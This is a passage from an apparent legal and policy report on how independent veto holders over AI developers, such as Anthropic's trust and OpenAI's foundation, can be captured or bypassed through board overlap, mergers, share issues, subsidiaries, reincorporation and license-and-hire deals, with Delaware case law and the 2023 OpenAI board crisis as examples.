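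The ruling is also not final. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

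If the ruling stands, it could discourage developers from keeping the power to withdraw their own models. National Law Review points out that a software supplier might now count as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who hasn't paid. A developer that can switch off a model it considers dangerous has the same ability, and under the majority's reasoning the government could exclude it from defence work despite its good motive.

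## How the holder of a veto can be captured

The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic itself, but someone who wants to weaken a special share can instead try to influence the person or body that holds it. The holder is captured if it starts deferring to the company, an investor or a rival. The right then stays in the charter but no longer restrains anyone. Class votes and supermajorities don't prevent capture because they protect only the terms of the share.

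| Route | How the holder loses independence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The company influences who joins the holder's board | Outside nominators, and a deadline for filling vacancies |
| Overlapping boards | The same people run the company and oversee it | A minimum number of directors who sit only on the holder's board |
| Pay and careers | Members hope for money or a job from the company | Fixed fees, no equity, and a waiting period before taking a job there |
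| Information | The company decides what the holder learns | The holder's own staff, rights to documents, and outside evaluators |
| Purchase | A buyer acquires the holder or its share | A holder without owners, and limits on transfer |
| Sale of consent | The holder trades its refusal for money | Published reasons, and review by a regulator |

### Who picks the successors

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined, Anthropic said that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". Consultation gives managers a chance to steer the trustees away from candidates the managers find difficult, though it is less than a veto, and the company may know of conflicts of interest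 that the trustees don't.

Small amounts of influence over individual appointments can add up. If each appointment has a 30 per cent chance of producing a trustee who would never oppose management, the chance that at least three of the five trustees are this deferential is about 16 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if the chance for each appointment is 50 per cent. Three deferential trustees could then keep electing people like themselves and, with one-year terms, decline to re-elect the other two.

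Jeremy Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (2026) that four trustees were in office in late October 2026. They were Stubbs; the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was empty.

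The trustees had also left a seat on Anthropic's board unfilled, which mattered more because it removed the trust's majority. Before the listing, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the trust. In early October the trust's three directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, faced three directors elected by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, as loops points out.

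The trustees may have been taking their time to find a good candidate. A charter can make such delays harmless by letting the trust's remaining directors cast the votes of its empty seats, since Delaware law allows directors elected by a class of stock to have more than one vote each.

### Overlapping boards

Most of the foundation directors who oversee OpenAI Group also sit on its board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, eight of the foundation's nine directors sat on both boards, all except Zico Kolter. Larry Summers resigned the next month. In July 2026 David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Paul Christiano joined only the foundation's board in September. If nobody else has left, nine of the foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards.

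Suppose the company's board approves a launch that Kolter and Christiano consider reckless. The foundation could use its special share to replace the company's directors, but that would take six of its eleven votes. Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes, all from the nine people who also sit on the company board that approved the launch. They have more weight on the smaller safety committee, which can halt a release without replacing any directors.

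The attorneys general of California and Delaware foresaw this problem. According to Not For Private Gain, their agreements with OpenAI gave the foundation a year from the restructuring to find at least one director besides Kolter who would sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano's appointment met that requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. The agreements also require directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each, which can help them recognise a conflict but doesn't change how they vote.

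Overlap between the two boards has one advantage, which is that a foundation director who also sits on the company's board hears about problems early. A foundation with no directors on the company's board would be more independent but probably less well informed.

The agreements also require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run businesses that OpenAI features on its website as customers. That conflict is fairly mild, since a bank can buy its AI elsewhere. The coalition also wants to know whether the foundation has its own lawyers. If it relied on the company's, people who work for the company would be advising the foundation on overruling it.

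Anthropic's design avoids this, because its trustees choose directors instead of serving as directors themselves.

### Pay and careers

Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Bernanke joined, so they lose nothing if a delayed model lowers the share price. Even with a ban on equity, fees, donations and jobs can still influence trustees. A fee does little harm if the trust agreement fixes it in advance, but a fee that managers can raise or cut gives them some leverage over the trustees.

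The clearest career conflict so far involves Cuéllar. Kahn reports that he left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company beforehand. But the remaining trustees now know such a move is possible, and a trustee who would like an executive post has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust would remove most of that temptation, but it would also deter some good candidates.

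Paul Christiano was one of Anthropic's first five trustees. He left in 2024 for a US government post on AI safety and now helps oversee OpenAI, while still advising the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his work for the center he stays out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. Similar moves are likely because the pool of qualified people is small.

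Donations are a less visible way to capture a trustee. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofit organisations, Anthropic has promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity. A large grant to a trustee's employer could influence that trustee without breaching the ban on equity. The rule leaves this gap, though this report does not allege that anyone has used it. Trustees could close the gap by disclosing such grants and standing aside from decisions that affect the donor.

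OpenAI's foundation, like a government with a public stake, would lose money if a safety pause lowered the company's value. *Not For Private Gain* puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. The directors would not lose money themselves, but the foundation would have less to give to the causes they care about.

### Dependence on the company for information

Trustees can act against a dangerous model only if they hear about it. Anthropic's safety policy has called for managers to consult the trust on policy changes, and to send it their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. This gives the trustees time to object or to call their directors before a launch. But the company's own staff write those reports. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI research, so they would need expert help to find what a report had left out.

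The trust's directors give it a second source of information. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Directors can demand documents that trustees might have to request. But Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and Liddell is a former White House official, so they too depend on specialists to interpret technical evidence.

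In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Even if the trustees had urged that decision, their support would be weak evidence of independence, because the managers wanted it too. A better test would be a launch that the managers favoured and the trustees opposed.

The trust can also speak publicly through a commentary at the end of Anthropic's annual public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026). This commentary would be a natural place to record a disagreement, though the company publishes the report.

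Outside evaluators can reduce this dependence if they are independent themselves. On 14 September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass published a post attacking METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models from Anthropic and other developers. The post drew nearly 5 million views, and its main target was METR's funding rather than the trust. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass claimed that Anthropic shares owned by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund philanthropies that support METR. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos did not check his claims.

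Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares were "entirely in our foundation" and did not benefit him personally. Bass had named Coefficient Giving as one of the philanthropies involved, but its head, Alexander Berger, said it had not received the shares. METR says it takes no money from AI developers, although they give it substantial free access to their models for testing.

These answers address the charge of personal enrichment better than the milder charge of a conflict of interest. A foundation that owns Anthropic stock has more to give away when the stock rises, whoever benefits in the end. Still, a donor's shareholding is a much weaker link than a payment from Anthropic would be, and Bass's post doesn't show that the shareholding changed any of METR's findings. If Anthropic's trustees came to rely on METR, they could reduce the risk by also consulting an evaluator with different funders.

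### Musk's bid for OpenAI's nonprofit

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors that included his AI company, xAI, offered $97.4 billion for all the assets of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI. A nonprofit has no shares for an outsider to buy, but this one's assets included its control of the business, so a sale would have put a competitor in charge of OpenAI.

Sam Altman turned the offer down on social media the same day. Two days later Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. On 14 February the board rejected the bid unanimously, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

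An ordinary company's directors might have found it harder to refuse. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price. A charity's directors have even more freedom because a charity has no shareholders.

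Musk's offer still had some effect, because it put a price on control just as OpenAI was negotiating what the nonprofit should receive for giving it up. Anything below $97.4 billion would have been difficult to defend to the attorneys general. The nonprofit eventually kept control and received equity worth about $130 billion. The bid can't be the only reason for the larger figure, since investors' valuation of OpenAI rose from $157 billion four months before the bid to about $500 billion by the restructuring.

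The bid failed because the directors did not want to sell, a safeguard that lasts only while directors who oppose a sale are in office. Today the foundation would also have to notify California's attorney general before consenting to a change of control.

### Selling consent for a price

A holder can also keep its share and sell its vote on a single decision. In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), a shareholder of Texas International Airlines held enough of one share class to block a reorganisation, and planned to do so because the deal would leave it with a large tax bill. The airline lent it about $3.3 million on favourable terms so that it could avoid the tax, and the shareholder dropped its objection. The Delaware Court of Chancery called this vote-buying but did not treat it as automatically illegal. It would instead review such a bargain for fairness, and it gave weight to the approval of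 the airline's independent shareholders.

Trustees who took money for themselves in return for consent would breach their duties. An offer to fund their cause is harder to judge. Suppose a buyer with a poor safety record wants to acquire an AI developer, and offers $10 billion for medical research if the foundation that holds the veto agrees. The foundation's trustees could honestly conclude that the research would do more good than refusing. If they reasoned this way about each new offer, the foundation would end up with a large endowment and little influence over AI.

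A charter could prohibit payments for consent, but this would also rule out useful bargains, such as consent to a share issue in return for a safety budget. Requiring the holder to publish its reasons and give a regulator time to examine them would still allow those bargains.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is the longest test of an independent board inside a larger company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for two decades.

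In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever investments worth nearly $1 billion in total. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, against the board's wishes. Unilever later dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest. Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company.

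Magnum targeted the board's membership. In December 2025 it introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. In August 2026 Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation, as Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Ben Cohen, the other founder, says the company added the directors improperly and is undermining the social mission's independence. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement".

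A nine-year limit is normal, and British governance guidance treats longer service as a reason to doubt a director's independence. But Magnum imposed it during a dispute with the directors it removed. If Cohen is right, the board keeps the same formal powers, but the company it is supposed to restrain has influenced who sits on it.

The courts haven't settled the matter. Days before the announcement, a federal judge dismissed major parts of a lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing Ben & Jerry's, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Wells-Spackman says that several claims about corporate control and money survived.

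### Guardians whom nobody can remove

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He worries about a mission's guardians answering to nobody. He and Idan Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that the guardians will harm investors and defeat their own purpose. Fried told Gioino that Ben & Jerry's directors "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the cost to Unilever, and were hard to remove.

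Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Fried thinks the foundation's directors are no more constrained today. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but argues that a structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable.

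The evidence for the harm to investors is weaker than it looks, because the boycotts probably explain only part of the fall in Unilever's share price. Gioino reports that the shares fell 8 per cent in the first week after the 2021 announcement and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. But in that first week Unilever also warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margins, and the six months ended with its unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business.

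OpenAI's case also only partly fits Fried's worry. The directors had very little formal accountability in 2023, and no investor could remove them, but they were informally accountable to the staff. They gave way within days because the staff could quit. Fried says Altman selected the current board, which would be a clear case of capture through succession. That is slightly overstated, since one current director, Adam D'Angelo, was also on the board that dismissed Altman.

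Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. He expects that trustees who know this will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". He acknowledges that nobody has tested this yet. The same feature is a weakness when a shutdown is needed. Investors would object most to a long halt in training, so that is when the trustees would be under the most pressure to back down. If the threat of removal changes their decision, investors have captured them without voting.

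Trustees could serve a single long term and be removed only for misconduct, and only by a court or an outside panel. They would have no reason to please anyone in order to be reappointed, but they could still be removed for ignoring their duties. The arrangement would not help investors who thought the trustees were acting honestly but making bad decisions.

### Steward-ownership

Another way to limit an unaccountable guardian is to let it decide very little. Under steward-ownership, the people who run a company hold nearly all of its votes but cannot take its profits or sell it for personal gain. An outside foundation holds a golden share, often with 1 per cent of the votes. The foundation can veto a sale of the company or a change to the clauses that protect its purpose, but the managers can outvote it on everything else. Investors usually receive non-voting shares with limited profits.

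Ecosia, a search engine in Berlin that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, adopted this structure in 2018. Its owners, Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, gave up their right to sell the company for profit or take dividends from it. The Purpose Foundation, which holds similar shares in other companies, received a 1 per cent stake and the veto. Ecosia still operates on these terms.

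A foundation that holds veto shares in many companies is harder to capture than most veto holders. No single company matters much to its income or its staff's careers, it needs little inside information to recognise a sale, and it has no profits to protect. The main risk is that someone captures the foundation and gains influence over the vetoes at all of those companies at once.

At an AI developer, a foundation with such a share could block a sale to a careless rival. The managers would still make the decisions about training and would have no reason even to tell the foundation about them.

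## How a veto can be bypassed, and the clauses that prevent it

Even when an independent holder refuses consent, the company may be able to reach the same result through a step its charter doesn't mention. Delaware courts often allow this under the doctrine of independent legal significance, which treats each procedure in the corporation statute as separate. A company that cannot do something under one section may therefore be able to do it under another.

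### Mergers

In a merger, one company absorbs another, and the agreement can replace existing shares with cash or other shares. Under the Delaware Code, the board must submit the agreement to shareholders, but the merger section gives no class a separate vote. The class vote in section 242 applies only to charter amendments. A company that can't delete a veto by amendment may therefore be able to remove it by merger.

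Warner Communications did something similar in 1989. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock at $70 a share and planned to merge a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would replace Warner's Series B preferred stock with new preferred stock in Time. A subsidiary of Chris-Craft Industries owned all of the Series B stock. Warner's charter required the approval of two-thirds of Series B to "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a way that hurt the series. For the purposes of the motion, Warner and Time accepted that the exchange would hurt the series.

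Chancellor Allen (1989), in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, held that Series B had no separate vote because the harm came from the exchange of shares in the merger, and the charter amendment that followed was only a formality. Another clause protected the preferred stock's rights in language close to section 242's, which suggested that its drafters also had amendments in mind. The charter did mention mergers elsewhere, but it gave Series B a vote only if the new stock was not the issuing company's highest-ranking stock.

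Nine years later, a few more words in Avatex's charter changed the outcome. Avatex created a shell company, Xetava, and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava. The merger would eliminate Avatex's charter and give its preferred shareholders about 73 per cent of Xetava's common stock. They objected because they believed the preferred stock represented all of Avatex's value. The charter required two-thirds of one preferred series to approve any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

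In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), Chief Justice Veasey held that this phrase gave the series a class vote. In a consolidation, two companies form a new one and both old charters lapse. Veasey reasoned that by including the word "consolidation", the drafters must have meant to cover deals in which the charter disappears, and that a merger that nullified the charter amounted to its repeal. He also told future drafters what each type of wording would achieve.

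| Charter wording | Harmful amendment | Merger that harms the class by removing its charter rights | Other mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on amendment, alteration or repeal | Class vote | No class vote | No class vote |
| The same, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Class vote | Class vote | No class vote |
| Vote on any merger | Class vote under section 242 | Class vote | Class vote |

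The middle wording may not be enough for a golden share. The Avatex investors accepted that they would have no class vote on a merger that cashed them out. That may suit an investor who gets a good price, but a purpose trust could lose its veto over an AI developer for a few dollars. A golden share therefore needs to carry a vote on any merger, whichever company survives.

### Juniper's merger with its own subsidiary

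*Benchmark v. Vague* (2002) shows that a carefully negotiated charter can still have many gaps. The venture capital firm Benchmark invested early in Juniper Financial, a credit card company. The Canadian bank CIBC later invested $145 million and gained control, including six of the eleven board seats. In 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, which only CIBC would provide, in return for new stock that ranked above Benchmark's.

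Juniper first considered amending its charter, but realised that the early investors could block this. It then created a subsidiary, planned to merge it into Juniper, and wrote the charter changes into the merger agreement. The whole transaction would cut the early investors' stake from about 29 to 7 per cent. It would also cut the amount due to them ahead of common shareholders in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

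Benchmark asked the Court of Chancery to stop the deal. In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2002) refused on 15 July, the day before the planned merger. The charter gave the early investors a vote on any action that would "materially adversely change" their rights, but the clause did not mention mergers, so it gave them no vote on this one. The clause in *Warner* had failed for the same reason. The drafters wrote Benchmark's clause after *Avatex*, and Noble expected them to know that decision.

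Another clause required the early investors' vote before Juniper could "authorize or issue" higher-ranking stock. Noble called Benchmark's argument "appealing and rational", but held that the clause did not cover stock authorised through a merger. A neighbouring clause did cover some mergers, which suggested that the drafters had deliberately left mergers out of this one. The neighbouring clause didn't help Benchmark either, because it applied only if Juniper merged into another company, and Juniper survived this merger.

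The early investors did have a right to vote on the last step, because Juniper would "issue" the new stock after the merger. But they had agreed in 2001 that CIBC could waive such votes, unless the waiver would "diminish or alter" their "financial or economic rights". Noble found this exception ambiguous and interpreted it against Benchmark. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision the following year.

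The judge also weighed the harm on each side. Without CIBC's money, Juniper expected to be liquidated, which would have left Benchmark with almost nothing. An AI developer running out of cash could make a similar argument against a trust that opposed a rescue by a careless buyer.

These rulings are reasonably defensible because special rights are bargains, usually between experienced parties, and a fixed reading of standard phrases lets everyone know in advance what they have agreed to. A broad reading of *Warner*'s clause would have given Series B a veto over every merger that hurt it, which its drafters had apparently chosen not to grant. Still, the approach rewards planners who choose a procedure in order to get around a veto. Avatex created Xetava solely to carry out the merger and eliminate the preferred shareholders' rights. Neither *Avatex* nor *Benchmark* decided whether the directors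 had breached their duties, so a holder without a class vote might still have a case against the directors.

A veto can also fail if it is written as a right to consent rather than a right to vote. A parent that owns at least 90 per cent of a subsidiary's voting stock can absorb it without a shareholder vote. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Upholds Short Form Merger With Odd Vote* describes *Matulich v. Aegis* (2007), in which a minority shareholder had the right to consent to major events but not to vote on them. The court held that the two rights were different and that the merger was valid. If the shareholder had held a right to vote, the parent would also have needed to own 90 per cent of that shareholder's class of stock. A golden share in a subsidiary should therefore carry an express right to vote on mergers.

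### New shares

A company can remove a blocking minority's veto by issuing new ordinary shares, though this doesn't affect the veto of a golden share. Suppose a sale needs at least two-thirds of the votes, and an investor who opposes it has 35 votes out of 100. If the board issues five new shares to an ally, the other shareholders have 70 votes out of 105, exactly two-thirds, and can approve the sale. The board can usually issue the new shares without a shareholder vote if the charter has already authorised them.

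A common protection is the right to buy a proportionate part of each new share issue. Benchmark had this right at Juniper, but it helps only a holder who can afford the shares. To keep a 10 per cent stake while an AI developer raised $30 billion, the holder would have to spend $3 billion. A purpose trust would be better off with a veto over new voting stock, or with a fixed percentage of the votes like the one Anthropic's founders have.

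A company can also bypass a veto by issuing more shares of the protected class. If a charter authorises three golden shares and the trust holds one, the board could issue the other two to allies, who would outvote the trust in the class vote. To prevent this, the charter should authorise only one share and preserve the trust's class vote on any increase in that number. OpenAI Group needs its foundation's approval to issue more Class N shares, which prevents the same tactic.

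The veto over new stock should also cover each stage of the process, as Juniper's clause did. That clause applied when the company authorised stock, issued it or obligated itself to issue it, and it included securities convertible into stock. It also needed the merger wording from *Avatex*, and it should not have let another investor waive the veto.

### Assets and subsidiaries

A veto over mergers does not automatically cover a sale of the business. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Hariton v. Arco Elec., Inc.* (1963), one company transferred its assets to another for shares, then planned to dissolve and distribute those shares to its own shareholders. A shareholder argued that this was in effect a merger. A Pennsylvania court had accepted a similar argument in 1958, but the Delaware court rejected this one because the law provides separate procedures for mergers and asset sales.

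The legal separation between asset sales and mergers isn't complete. In a 2026 case involving Hatteras Funds, the Delaware Court of Chancery said it could recognise the similarity between the two without abandoning independent legal significance. A drafter would be unwise to rely on that, and can list both in the veto clause.

Bypasses that use a subsidiary are harder to prevent. A Delaware company can move all its assets into a wholly owned subsidiary without asking its shareholders, though a later sale of those assets may still need their vote. Suppose the subsidiary keeps the models but issues new shares that give a buyer 60 per cent of its votes. The buyer now controls the models, although neither company has sold them. A court might treat the linked steps as a single sale, but if the veto restricts only "the company", the company could argue that it does not cover shares issued by the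 subsidiary.

The clause should forbid the company to let any subsidiary carry out a protected act, and list share issues by subsidiaries among those acts. It should also name key assets, such as model weights, source code and computing contracts, since a dispute over what counts as "substantially all" of an AI developer's assets could take months. The parent's charter doesn't directly bind the subsidiary's directors, so the holder can also have a golden share in the subsidiary for stronger protection.

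### Reincorporation in another state

A company can also leave Delaware by converting into a company of another state, with a new charter under that state's law. Tripadvisor and its parent decided to move to Nevada, where directors and controlling shareholders face less risk of lawsuits. The move would have failed without the controlling shareholder's votes, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion Out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025).

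Minority shareholders sued, and the Court of Chancery held that the defendants would have to prove the move was entirely fair. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Maffei v. Palkon* in February 2025 and applied the business judgment rule, under which courts usually defer to directors. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) explains that protection from unspecified future lawsuits was too speculative to count as a special benefit for the people who approved the move. Tripadvisor had acted on a "clear day", when the move would not affect any pending or threatened lawsuit.

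*Maffei* makes a move harder to challenge when a controlling shareholder supports it, although the case concerned directors' duties rather than a class veto. Shareholders who relied only on the merger wording in *Avatex* would have to argue that "or otherwise" included a conversion. Noble discusses an earlier case, *Sullivan Money Management v. FLS Holdings*, in which the same two words did not make a clause on amendments cover mergers. A safer clause names conversion and any other transfer to a new state or country. It should also require the new charter to repeat the holder's rights in full, because default rules may be weaker elsewhere.

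The timing of a move also matters. The Supreme Court noted that its standard of review could be different if directors had taken steps towards a particular improper transaction before leaving. If an AI developer's board moved the company to Nevada a month after a trust had refused a sale, it would struggle to show that it had acted on a "clear day", with no particular transaction in mind.

At Anthropic, the founders could probably win a shareholder vote for a move with their 50.1 per cent, but the board would have to propose it first, and the trust's directors could refuse.

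### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A buyer can get most of what it wants from an AI developer without buying the company, by paying for a licence to the technology and hiring the people who built it. The developer survives as a legal entity, usually with fewer staff and a different business.

Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI in March 2024. It hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the roughly 70 employees. It reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, most of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to compensate its investors and turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

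In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 of its 130 employees. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to obtain a non-exclusive licence and buy out the company's investors. Character.AI kept its chatbot service but mostly stopped building large models of its own. It thus ended its most advanced research without a dissolution, merger or sale, and the researchers continued their work at Google.

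A much larger deal followed in December 2025, when the chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia also hired Jonathan Ross, who founded Groq, along with its president and other staff. The reported price was about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Groq remained independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service.

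These deals avoid some consent rights but leave others in place, depending on the charter.

| Consent right | Effect on a license-and-hire deal |
|---|---|
| Veto over mergers | Avoided, since neither company absorbs the other |
| Veto over a sale of most of the stock | Avoided, unless the buyer also takes shares |
| Veto over a sale of substantially all assets | Usually avoided if the licence is non-exclusive |
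| Veto over exclusive licences | Avoided by a non-exclusive licence |
| Veto over major licences of any kind | Applies |
| Veto over dividends and share buybacks | Applies when the company passes the money to shareholders |
| Right to appoint most directors | Lets the holder's directors refuse the licence, but not the resignations |

The veto over dividends and buybacks can discourage these deals, because investors support them in order to get paid. If the developer needed a trust's consent to distribute more than, say, $100 million, the trust could hold up the payment and remove much of the reason for the deal. But the buyer could instead buy the investors' shares directly, as long as the charter let the investors sell.

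Competition regulators can treat such a deal as a merger even if it is not structured as one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did so with Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection in September 2024, deciding that it could review the deal, which it then cleared. But a Delaware court deciding whether a share class has a veto would start from the charter's wording, so the regulator's view would not help a class whose clause said only "merger".

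No charter can require researchers to stay. Many AI developers are in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A developer can offer shares that employees forfeit if they leave early, but a rich buyer can compensate them for the loss. The developer can also ask partners to promise not to recruit its staff, though antitrust law limits such promises.

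### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

OpenAI's directors faced the threat of such a departure when they dismissed Sam Altman. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation.

On Friday, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president that evening. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned the same night. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

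**Saturday.** Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and the directors began talks with him.

On Sunday the talks failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

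On Monday, employees published a letter that called on the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. The signatories threatened to join the new team at Microsoft, which they said had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually did. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

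Late on Tuesday evening, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats.

The board kept its legal power throughout. The directors could have kept Shear in charge and let the employees leave. OpenAI would still have owned its models, but would have had few people to run or improve them. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had a licence to much of its technology, so the departing staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft.

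Fewer employees may have been willing to leave than signed the letter threatening to. Signing was easier than changing jobs, and nobody knows how many would have left. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the directors had to decide before they could find out whether the employees would follow through.

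Better contracts with OpenAI's partners and suppliers might have made leaving less attractive to the staff, although better drafting could not have kept them. A licence could bar a partner from using OpenAI's technology to continue a project that OpenAI's board had stopped for safety reasons, or a computing supplier could agree not to give the departing team the capacity reserved for that project. Microsoft would have had little reason to accept such terms after investing billions, so OpenAI would have needed to ask for them earlier. The directors might also have kept more support among employees if they had explained their reasons in detail that week.

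### A veto over a sale, tested route by route

Suppose a purpose trust holds the only Class V share in a private AI developer. The charter requires the trust's consent before the company may "sell all or substantially all of its assets, or merge into another company". A rival offers $40 billion for the company. The trustees refuse consent because the rival has released dangerous models before, but the directors and holders of 70 per cent of the ordinary votes want the deal.

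| Route | Result under the original clause | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the veto by amendment | Fails | The existing class vote under section 242 |
| Merge the rival's subsidiary into the developer and cancel Class V for cash | Probably succeeds, because the developer does not merge "into" another company | A Class V vote on any merger |
| Issue more Class V shares to an ally | Succeeds if the charter authorises spare shares | A limit of one share, which only the trust can raise |
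| Move the models to a subsidiary that issues most of its shares to the rival | May succeed | A veto that covers subsidiaries and their share issues |
| Convert to a Nevada company with a new charter | May succeed | A Class V vote on conversion |
| Buy the ordinary shares from their holders | Succeeds, though Class V survives | Limits on transfers or on one holder's votes |
| License the models and hire the researchers | Succeeds | A veto over the licence, but nothing can stop the hiring |

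A redrafted clause could close most of these routes. It would bar the company and its subsidiaries from completing a protected act, directly or indirectly, "whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, transfer, licence or otherwise", unless Class V, voting as a separate class, approved it. The clause would list the protected acts, name the model weights as a protected asset, and make void any protected act completed without that vote. Only the trust could waive the clause.

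The clause would need limits, because an AI developer licenses its technology every day and could hardly do business if every customer contract needed the trust's approval. The veto could cover only licences that transfer model weights or are worth more than $500 million. A buyer might split a large licence into several smaller ones, so the clause should add together the value of all deals with the same buyer over two years.

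Direct purchases of shares are harder to stop. The company isn't a party to them, so a clause that restricts only the company's acts doesn't apply. Delaware law allows limits on transfers, but a limit adopted after shares are issued binds only holders who agree to or vote for it, so the developer needs the limit in its charter before it raises money. If it later lists on a stock exchange, where shares must trade freely, a cap on any single holder's votes would be more practical. The rival could then own most of the company without being able to choose its board.

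Even if the redrafted clause blocks every other route, the rival can still offer jobs to the researchers. Suppose 80 of the developer's 100 researchers accept. The trust can refuse to license the weights, and the developer can sue anyone who takes its code or trade secrets, so the rival has to train a new model. With those researchers and enough chips, it might do so in less than a year.

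## Who can enforce a veto

When a company ignores a veto, a court can intervene only if someone with standing, the legal right to sue, brings a case. The holder of a special share almost always has standing. Far fewer people have standing to sue if the holder neglects to use the share's powers.

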